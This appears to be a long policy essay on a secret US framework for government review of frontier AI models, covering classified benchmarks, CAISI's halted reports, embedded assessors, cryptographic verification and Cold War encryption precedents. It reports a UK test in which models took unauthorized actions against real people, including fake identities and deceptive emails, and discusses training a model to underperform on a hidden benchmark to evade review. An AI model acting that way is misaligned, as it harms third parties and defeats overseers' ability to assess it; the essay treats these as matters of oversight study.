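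The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls turned every later request into an implicit threat. The center is on the left, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already made much the same argument from the right. The Anthropic and OpenAI episodes came before the framework existed, so they don't show how officials would treat a developer that declined to join it, but they do give a developer's lawyers good reason to advise against declining.

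A small developer with a less capable model may face the opposite problem. The government has shown no sign of forcing such a company to submit anything, but the company might want a review to reassure its customers and not know how to get one.

### Secret or only unpublished

The White House finished the framework, which describes how reviews work, by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework is unclassified but not public.

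| Part of the process | Status | What an outsider can know |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark | Classified by the order | That it exists and measures advanced cyber capabilities |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified, as Constantin reports | That the NSA director decides it |
| Framework for reviews | Unclassified but unpublished | What people briefed on it have told reporters |
| Choice of trusted partners | No published criteria | The general purpose given in the order |
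| Assessments of models | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | What companies choose to announce |

Engineers without a clearance may not read the threshold because it is classified. The framework is not classified, so the White House could publish it without declassifying anything. Secrecy law therefore does not explain why outsiders can't read the framework.

Parts of the framework might still deserve protection. The order requires it to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and a full description of how the government guards an unreleased model could help someone steal it. Officials could withhold those passages and publish the rest, and they have not explained why they don't. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that the White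 House declined to comment.

### Who has seen it

Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House on August 4. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, and quotes a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

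Reports conflict on whether the largest developers saw the framework earlier. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) followed an earlier Semafor report that these three and Meta had not yet seen any details. The companies may have seen an early draft but not the final text. If they helped shape the framework, they had a larger advantage than advance notice alone.

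According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A company that has read it may therefore still be unsure whether its next model is covered, unless officials tell it.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they have been released. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, a review before release would be more valuable for it than for a closed one. Nolan notes that the exclusion covers the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies were unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review anyway, but American open-weight developers might have.

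Axios' sources also expected many firms with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. Excluding them makes sense if testers are scarce and the aim is to find the most dangerous hacking tools first, but it leaves these firms without feedback from the people who know most about the hazard. It is also unclear which companies are taking part, since the NSA's deputy director would not name them in late August, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

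### Locking out the developer's own staff

During the review, the submitted model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the framework would limit access by the developer's own employees. Internal access is a risk because a company can use an unreleased model for weeks, and an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. A thief who stole the model during the review would also have it before defenders could prepare.

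The limits could nevertheless delay work on safeguards. If government testers find a way past a model's refusals in the first week, the company's engineers need access to the model to reproduce the problem, retrain a misuse classifier and check that the new version still answers ordinary questions. It is unclear whether the framework has an exception for them. Without one, the repair might have to wait until the review ends.

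Officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible, so their results will apply to the product people use. But a developer that learns of a serious problem a month before launch has fewer ways to fix it than one that learns of it during training. It can add a filter or delay the release, but it probably can't afford to retrain the main model.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a more attractive target for attackers. The logs and secure rooms reduce that risk, though perhaps not enough to reassure a company handing over its most valuable asset.

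### The end of CAISI's public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, news came out that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a growing debate in Washington over who should assess these systems. Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

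On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and one other official to ask that CAISI resume publishing its research on frontier AI models. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter in full. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helps American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked for publication "to the extent possible", which would let officials withhold anything dangerous.

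One reason to hold some reports back is that criminals could use a public ranking of models by hacking ability to choose one. That reason doesn't apply well to the DeepSeek research, because a hostile government can test an open-weight model for itself. Small businesses that want to use the model probably can't do their own testing.

The halt came during a difficult year for CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June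 to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to abolish but would not by itself require it to publish.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November CAISI still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. Some work has come out through partners, such as Scale AI's chemistry benchmark in October. Otherwise the public has to rely largely on what companies choose to repeat. When Anthropic wrote that CAISI had found the company's repaired safeguards extraordinarily strong, readers had no government report to check the claim against. Anthropic's summary may be accurate, but companies are more likely to quote good results than bad ones, so a series of such announcements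 would look reassuring even if the testers were often worried.

### Attempts to get the framework published

In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, summarizes their complaint that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else has to work without seeing the rules. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had compared the framework to a safety rulebook, saying, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

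Some of the critics want quite different things. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, fears that the secret process will become an arbitrary and burdensome form of licensing. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to run the oversight in public. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Publishing the framework would help each of them argue about its contents, but it would not settle whether the government should review models at all.

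Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, reported on September 3 that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework after requesting the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government quickly released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two White House officials who had joined the discussions. Even unclassified records can be exempt from release, for example because they contain officials' internal deliberations or a company's business secrets. Protect Democracy's lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, expected to agree on a schedule for further documents.

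*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and there is no public sign that the White House has released it since. In October, the administration also launched the Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up a body to write their own safety and security standards. Because the body would be private, it could publish its standards, but it could also leave the same few companies writing rules for competitors who were not consulted.

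### Would a published threshold help attackers?

Supporters of secrecy have a strong argument for withholding the benchmark itself. Good hacking exercises may rely on unpatched flaws or on methods that only the NSA knows, and publishing the exercises would reveal both to attackers. Models could also overfit to published exercises, which would ruin the test, as Scale AI feared with its chemistry questions.

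The argument for secrecy is weaker for the threshold. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 secret exercises, a model counts as covered if it solves at least 50. If the NSA published only the number 50 and a general description of the exercises, an attacker would learn roughly how capable a model has to be to be covered. That might lead the attacker to models just below the threshold, which have had no review. But an attacker can also find capable models by trying them.

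A developer would gain more. It could write its own exercises to fit the description, and if its model solved 20 of them, or 80, it would know fairly well what to expect. It would know less if the score were close to the threshold of 50, because a model that solves 45% of such exercises would still reach 50 by luck in about 18% of tests. A published number would therefore still leave some developers guessing, but far fewer than now.

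Developers who wanted to avoid a review and had the exercises could train a model to fail those 100 without weakening its other hacking skills. If they had only the threshold and a description of the exercises, they would have to make the model worse at the whole subject or train it to perform below its ability, which is harder to do without leaving traces. Most of the protection against cheating therefore comes from keeping the exercises secret. Keeping the threshold secret adds a little more, because developers who don't know it can't aim for a score just below it.

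De Mooy points to a precedent in export controls. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware, while keeping its methods of assessment secret, so companies could look up whether a product needed a license. The comparison is imperfect because two laboratories can test the same model's hacking ability and disagree, which wouldn't happen if they were counting the bits in a key.

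The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training. An earlier federal rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as did California's SB 1047, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer knows how much computing a model will use before training starts, and publishing the threshold reveals nothing about hacking. However, the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger. De Mooy notes that more efficient methods get the same ability from less computing, and that a little additional training after the main run can change what a model can do. De Mooy would therefore use a public number only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do, some of which could stay secret.

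Uncertainty about the threshold might even help the government, but only if developers feel obliged to take part. In that case, cautious developers may submit models that fall below it. In a voluntary program, a company that can't tell whether the rules apply to it may stay away. Semafor reports that people in the industry expect this from firms that officials did not brief.

Even if the threshold were public, people who build safeguards would not know how well a misuse classifier has to work to satisfy officials, because the threshold measures how capable a model is. CAISI has often tested models with their safeguards reduced, and a developer could greatly improve its safeguards without changing the result of such a test. But the controls on Anthropic's models in June were a response to a reported weakness in safeguards. A developer that wants to avoid similar controls needs to know what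 detection rate the government expects, and for which kinds of request. Officials could publish that target without releasing any exercises.

### Companies outside the room

A company that attended the August briefing can start preparing months before its next release. It can set up the secure environment, arrange the logs and plan a launch date that leaves 30 days free. A company that did not attend has to guess at these requirements from news stories. It can approach the government about a particular model, as the order allows, but without knowing what confidentiality terms it would be accepting.

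The advantage is probably modest so far. Few small companies have a model that could plausibly cross a threshold designed for the most capable hacking tools, and those left out also avoid the delay and the limits on their staff. Nolan notes that this could help companies trying to catch up. But if hospitals and banks later began to insist on models that the government had reviewed, a company with an open-weight model could lose customers because it was never eligible for a review. Nobody has yet published evidence that buyers behave this way.

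Safety groups and academics lose more because they don't get the compensating freedom. A university team that builds tools to detect AI-assisted hacking has no model to submit or release to delay, and it doesn't know which abilities the government considers most dangerous. Since June, it has had no new CAISI reports to infer them from. The order allows agencies to share assessments with researchers "as appropriate", so officials could help such a team without changing any rules.

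### What British testers publish

The UK's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models but tells the public more. In the summer of 2026, it disclosed that two American models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, manipulated people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails.

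The disclosure was awkward for the institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber misuse classifiers. The institute also admitted that it did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets. Other testers can use this information to check their own network controls. As Nolan describes it, the account explains in general terms what the models did and includes no technical method that an attacker could copy.

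*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October the institute also published technical guidance on gaps in how developers and testers evaluate frontier models. A small developer anywhere can read and act on such guidance without a clearance, an invitation or US citizenship.

It is harder to tell how much the institute withholds, because outsiders can't count unpublished reports. It has the same reasons as the NSA to protect its test questions, and it probably says least about weapons, where even a general result can show which obstacles a model helps to overcome. The British example shows that a government can name a model and describe what went wrong while withholding the dangerous details, which is close to what Budd asked of CAISI, but it doesn't prove that everything could be public.

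The institute can also afford to do more. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. But its funding gives it no right to test American models. For access, it depends on developers and on its relations with Washington, which include a memorandum with CAISI on sharing research and tests. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments can be trusted partners under the framework, and the British government did not respond to Axios's questions. In October Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British testers may get new models later than they do now, and the public would wait longer for the most detailed government reports on American AI.

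## Auditing a safeguard whose criteria are secret

When officials write the secret criteria for a safeguard, government testers are not well placed to assure the public that the criteria are good. That assurance requires an auditor from outside government, who has to establish that the criteria describe the real hazard, that the safeguard meets them, and that it still meets them after the model, the safeguard or the criteria change.

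An auditor who can't read the criteria can't establish that they are right. From outside, a list of warning signs that omits a route to a weapon looks the same as a complete one. The auditor can partly check whether the safeguard meets the criteria, because someone with a clearance can run hidden test prompts and report the score. Changes are easiest to check, since the auditor can compare two versions without knowing why a prompt is harmful.

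Suppose an old version of a misuse classifier caught 190 of 200 hidden prompts and a new version catches 180 of the same 200. Because both versions faced the same prompts, the auditor can ignore those on which they agree. If the new version misses 12 that the old one caught and catches 2 that the old one missed, a split that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time between equally good versions. This gives the auditor good evidence that the safeguard got worse, without reading the prompts. Had the two versions faced different prompts, the drop from 95% to 90% could plausibly be luck. If officials have revised the criteria in the meantime, though, some labels may be out of date, and this comparison would not reveal it.

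### The Skipjack panel

In April 1993 the US government proposed an encryption system for telephones and computers that became known as Clipper, after its chip. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that every encrypted communication would begin with a copy of its key that the government could unlock, so investigators with a wiretap could read it. The NSA had designed the system's cipher, Skipjack, which was classified Secret. Buyers would have had to trust a cipher they could not examine, from an agency whose job includes intercepting communications.

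The president directed that respected outside experts see the Skipjack cipher and publish their findings. NIST invited 11, on condition that they get clearances and keep the cipher's details secret. Six declined. *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) is the report of the five who accepted. They met for three days in June and three in July, and worked separately in between. Skipjack's designer explained the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how its staff had tried to break the cipher.

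The panel compared Skipjack with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's existing public cipher. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long and those of DES were 56, so an attacker trying every key would have 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, trying every Skipjack key would cost as much after 36 years (24 × 1.5) as trying every DES key did in 1993. The panel also saw no significant risk of a shortcut to breaking Skipjack. It assumed throughout that the attacker knew the algorithm, and concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy.

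Brickell and colleagues openly acknowledged how much they relied on the NSA. An evaluation on the agency's scale would have taken many years, so they concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They ran some tests of their own, but on an NSA supercomputer and with help from NSA staff. Denning also asked Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who was not on the panel, to suggest tests. An AI auditor could likewise ask uncleared experts to propose tests for cleared staff to run.

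The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, which let outsiders check the panel's work. Within a year, cryptographers had found a shortcut for breaking a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 steps, but it did not work on the complete cipher. The panel's conclusion had held up, though with a smaller safety margin than its wording suggested.

The problem came from another part of the system. The panel had pointed out that users' security depended on the whole system, but it left the part that handled the government's copies of keys for a later report because that part was still being designed. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, by the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze (1994), described a flaw in the data field that carried the key copy. According to The New York Times (1994), the flaw would let two people hold a conversation that investigators could not unscramble, but it would not let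 a third party read anyone's messages.

NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective of securing communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. That was fair for ordinary users, whose messages were no less private than before. But the scheme was meant to catch criminals, and those who wanted to avoid a wiretap had the most reason to exploit the flaw.

Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with a prototype device, without access to the secret cipher. A cleared panel could similarly approve every item on a list of nuclear warning signs but miss a fault in the company's software that keeps some conversations from reaching the misuse classifier. People without clearance can look for such faults if the company gives them a working copy of the software to test.

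### Trusting the designer

Without a panel, users have to trust the designer. IBM developed DES in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the government adopted it in 1977. The cipher was public, but the designers kept secret how they had chosen its substitution tables, which do much of the scrambling. Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them.

In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. It worked well on several ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about the technique since 1974 and had chosen DES's tables to resist it. Publishing the criteria for the tables would have revealed the technique, which also worked on other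 people's ciphers.

The critics were therefore wrong about the secret part of DES, but they were right about its key length, which was public. They had complained from the start that 56 bits was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. An auditor who can't read the criteria for an AI safeguard should still closely examine what they can see, such as how many users it covers and what happens after it flags something.

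Another case began in 2000, when NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. As the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains, a fixed public procedure generated each curve from an arbitrary number called a seed. Anyone could confirm that a curve came from its seed, but the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. If the agency knew of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

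Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee said to have generated the seeds in 1997, had reportedly forgotten the phrase behind them. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) reproduced an argument that finding the original phrase would be "a pretty devastating blow" to the theory of a planted weakness. Valsorda offered a bounty for finding it. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 16, 2026) reported that one of Anthropic's internal models had taken less than half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, rather than a phrase. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) reports that Valsorda reproduced the result.

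That origin makes a planted weakness much less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because somebody could in principle have tried many clock times and kept a convenient one. The answer also came 26 years after NIST published the curves, long after people had to decide whether to use them. The NSA's record doesn't justify trusting the agency without evidence, either. Schneier's post distinguishes these curves from the constants in Dual_EC, a random number generator in which the agency did plant a backdoor.

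A dated record from 1997 could have dispelled much of the suspicion. Officials who write secret criteria for an AI safeguard could create such a record now by adding a long random string to the text and publishing a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor with a clearance, or a historian after declassification, could then use the hash to confirm which criteria existed on that date, but not whether they were any good.

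### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 AI companies began giving outside assessors desks in their offices. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did so because it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received what Anthropic calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools.

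*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the most detailed account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic outside the company's own announcement. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't disclose what the company removed.

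METR's first large report from inside Anthropic appeared on November 5. It estimates how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which has little to do with misuse, but it is the best available test of how much an embedded assessor can tell the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

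METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. For this report, the company could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The work began in August, before that announcement, so older terms may have applied.

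Within these limits, METR freely published its main conclusions about risk and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers can't form their own view of such evidence from a one-line description. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that Congress demand the full version.

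Even so, outsiders learned something they could not have learned from the company alone. In August, Anthropic had publicly said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. There, the company put its central estimate just under 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

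Earlier reviews had gone more smoothly under stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. A company's formal rights over a review therefore predict poorly how much it will redact. It may have much more to cut from a review based on months of access than from a light one.

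OpenAI took a narrower approach. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behavior such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

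OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Many safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced the company to invite any (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

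None of these agreements solves the problem of government secrets. A company can show an assessor its own files, but it can't grant a clearance, and neither company has announced any clearances for its assessors. An assessor with employee-like access to Anthropic could perhaps study the nuclear misuse classifier's code and count its flags. Seeing the list of warning signs would probably require the NNSA's permission, and seeing the secrets behind the list would probably require a clearance and a need to know.

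Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready for auditing at all. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies rarely make standardized safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Cotra is mainly concerned about whether people could lose control of AI, for which there are no settled measurements. A misuse classifier is easier to measure, because a company can commit to a detection rate and a false positive rate and an auditor can check both. The hard part is deciding whether to trust the hidden test.

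### Checking without revealing

Some technical methods let people check a secret without reading it. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted while a program processes it, and produces a signed record of which program ran. A developer could put its model into the enclave, a government could add secret test questions, and both would receive only the score. The nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using public biology questions and GPT-2, a small, old public model, in place of real secrets. The trial showed that the procedure works on a small scale.

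Both sides still have to trust the company that made the chip, and they have to inspect the program before it runs, since a badly written program could leak the questions through the score. They also have to trust whoever guards the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that could let someone with physical access to a server extract the secret keys that authenticate an enclave's reports. Like any other computer that handles classified questions, an enclave would need government authorization before anyone could load them into it.

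Companies that make DNA to order already use a related method. They want to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but the list could help an attacker, and the orders are their customers' trade secrets. SecureDNA, a free screening service, cuts each order into short pieces and scrambles them with a key that is split among several servers. It scrambles the hazard list the same way, so it can find matches without either side being able to read the other's sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum et al., 2024) reports running the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA from providers in the United States, Europe and China.

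Encrypted screening has been shown to handle real DNA orders, but users still have to trust that the servers' operators won't collude and that the people who chose the list of hazards left nothing important off it. An auditor can submit known hazards to see whether the system catches them, but can't find an omission that nobody thought to test for. The method also suits DNA better than conversation, because two people can ask for the same dangerous help without using any of the same phrases.

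An elegant method comes from nuclear arms control, where an inspector must confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads without learning how they are designed. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a solution that can be explained with marbles.

The owner of two closed cups wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number, which is 37. The owner secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts both buckets and finds 100 in each. The inspector learns that the cups matched, but not what they held. If the cups were unequal, the owner could adjust the buckets to hide the difference, but only by guessing which cup would go into which bucket. That guess would be right half the time, so the chance of cheating successfully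 ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

With warheads, the inspector fires neutrons through the object onto detectors that the owner has preloaded with the reverse of the expected pattern. A genuine warhead gives an even count, which reveals nothing, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on metal cubes rather than real warheads, and could tell whether two arrangements were the same without learning their shape or composition.

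This method proves only that two things match, so the inspector needs one warhead that is certainly real, for example one taken at random from a deployed missile. An AI auditor could use a match in a similar way. A cleared panel would first have to read and approve the secret list of warning signs. Cryptography could later show that the company was still running the same list, even to people who can't read it.

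### State laws on redactions and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks but lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows redactions on broadly similar grounds.

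These rules work better for trade secrets than for nuclear secrets. A company can usually explain that it removed the details of a training method. If it removed Restricted Data, even a description of the subject might be secret, and the reader could see only a redaction and the words "national security". Keeping the full text for five years helps only if someone authorized to read it asks for it.

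Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. But a state can't give its auditors clearances or order the NNSA to open its files. An auditor under the law could check whether a company followed its own procedures for a nuclear safeguard, but would probably have to trust the government that the criteria were right.

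### Federally funded research centers

The federal government already funds some organizations that could read the criteria. Federally funded research and development centers are run by universities or nonprofits but work mainly for agencies, under long-term contracts. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of them as outside assessors for Executive Order 14409. Its candidates are centers at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University.

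These centers have secure facilities, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the program in which outside assessors examine cloud services before the government approves them.

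The federation admits that another assessor would take more time and resources. It calls this "manageable" because the contracts and secure rooms already exist, but gives no estimate. The time may matter more than the money, since the assessor would have to finish within a review of at most 30 days or make the review longer. The assessor's staff would also have less time for other work, and Congress has long limited how much work the Defense Department may buy from its centers.

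The centers are also less independent of the government than of the companies. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the candidate center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also hosted the Skipjack panel, works for the NSA. A center might catch honest mistakes in a benchmark but hesitate to embarrass the agency that funds it.

Publishing the assessments would also be a problem. Carnegie Mellon produced the critical evaluation of the Pentagon's 2011 cyber pilot, but the Pentagon never published it. If the new assessors could report only to the agencies, the public would gain little. The Skipjack panel had less time and fewer resources than a research center, but its members had all agreed in advance to report publicly.

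### Judging an audit report that contains redactions

METR has developed a useful set of tests for redactions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined how much the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between METR and the company. Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four passages contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR supported all five redactions overall but thought the company could have published part of one. METR's first such review (2025) also found the redactions justified on balance.

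A reader can use those tests on a report about a safeguard with secret criteria, along with some from the cases above:

- Did the auditor read the criteria, or only see test scores? An auditor who saw only scores can't vouch for the criteria.
- Who removed each passage, the company or the government? A company can't blame secrecy law for a cut that protects its trade secrets.
- Could the company or the government have blocked the report, and was the auditor free to object to the redactions in public?
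- Which conclusions depend on the missing evidence? A good auditor marks them one by one.
- Would someone who read the full version be more worried than someone who read the public one? The auditor can answer this without revealing any details.
- What did the company leave out without marking it? METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerned a report with no requested redactions, but METR did not check whether the company had been right to leave other evidence out.
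- Which parts of the system did the auditor not examine? The Skipjack panel listed them, and Blaze found the flaw in one.
- Who wrote the test prompts, and had the builders seen them before?
- Which version of the safeguard did the auditor test, and which changes would require a new audit?
- Who pays the auditor, and who decides whether to hire the same one again?
- Can anyone else with a clearance, such as a congressional committee, read the full report and say publicly whether the summary is fair?

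## Deciding what to publish about hazards and defenses

An auditor who finds that a misuse classifier misses a dangerous subject has to decide whom to tell. So does an engineer who has built a better filter but knows that explaining it would help people evade it. In most fields they can choose, but for nuclear weapons the law leaves them little choice, because anyone who may have created Restricted Data must protect it and ask the Energy Department before releasing it.

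Someone who discovers a hazard can publish everything, which lets anyone check the result, repair the weakness or exploit it. They can instead publish a trimmed version without the dangerous details, but readers then have to take the result partly on trust. Under managed access, only vetted users get the hazardous data or tools, usually in tiers. The discoverer can also hand the discovery to the government and let officials decide what to publish. People often combine these options, for example by publishing a trimmed paper and offering the rest to vetted readers.

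### Cryptography and voluntary review

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that presenting papers on powerful new encryption methods at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only a home address but worked for the NSA. The institute went ahead with the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them in court, but the government took no action. The NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

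The government did use its power over patents to keep encryption inventions secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons or end date and didn't explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who planned to sell a cheap voice scrambler also received a secrecy order. Officials lifted both orders in 1978 after widely reported protests. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined invention secrecy, cryptography and Restricted Data in a single report, since in all three areas the government claimed power over knowledge that private people had produced.

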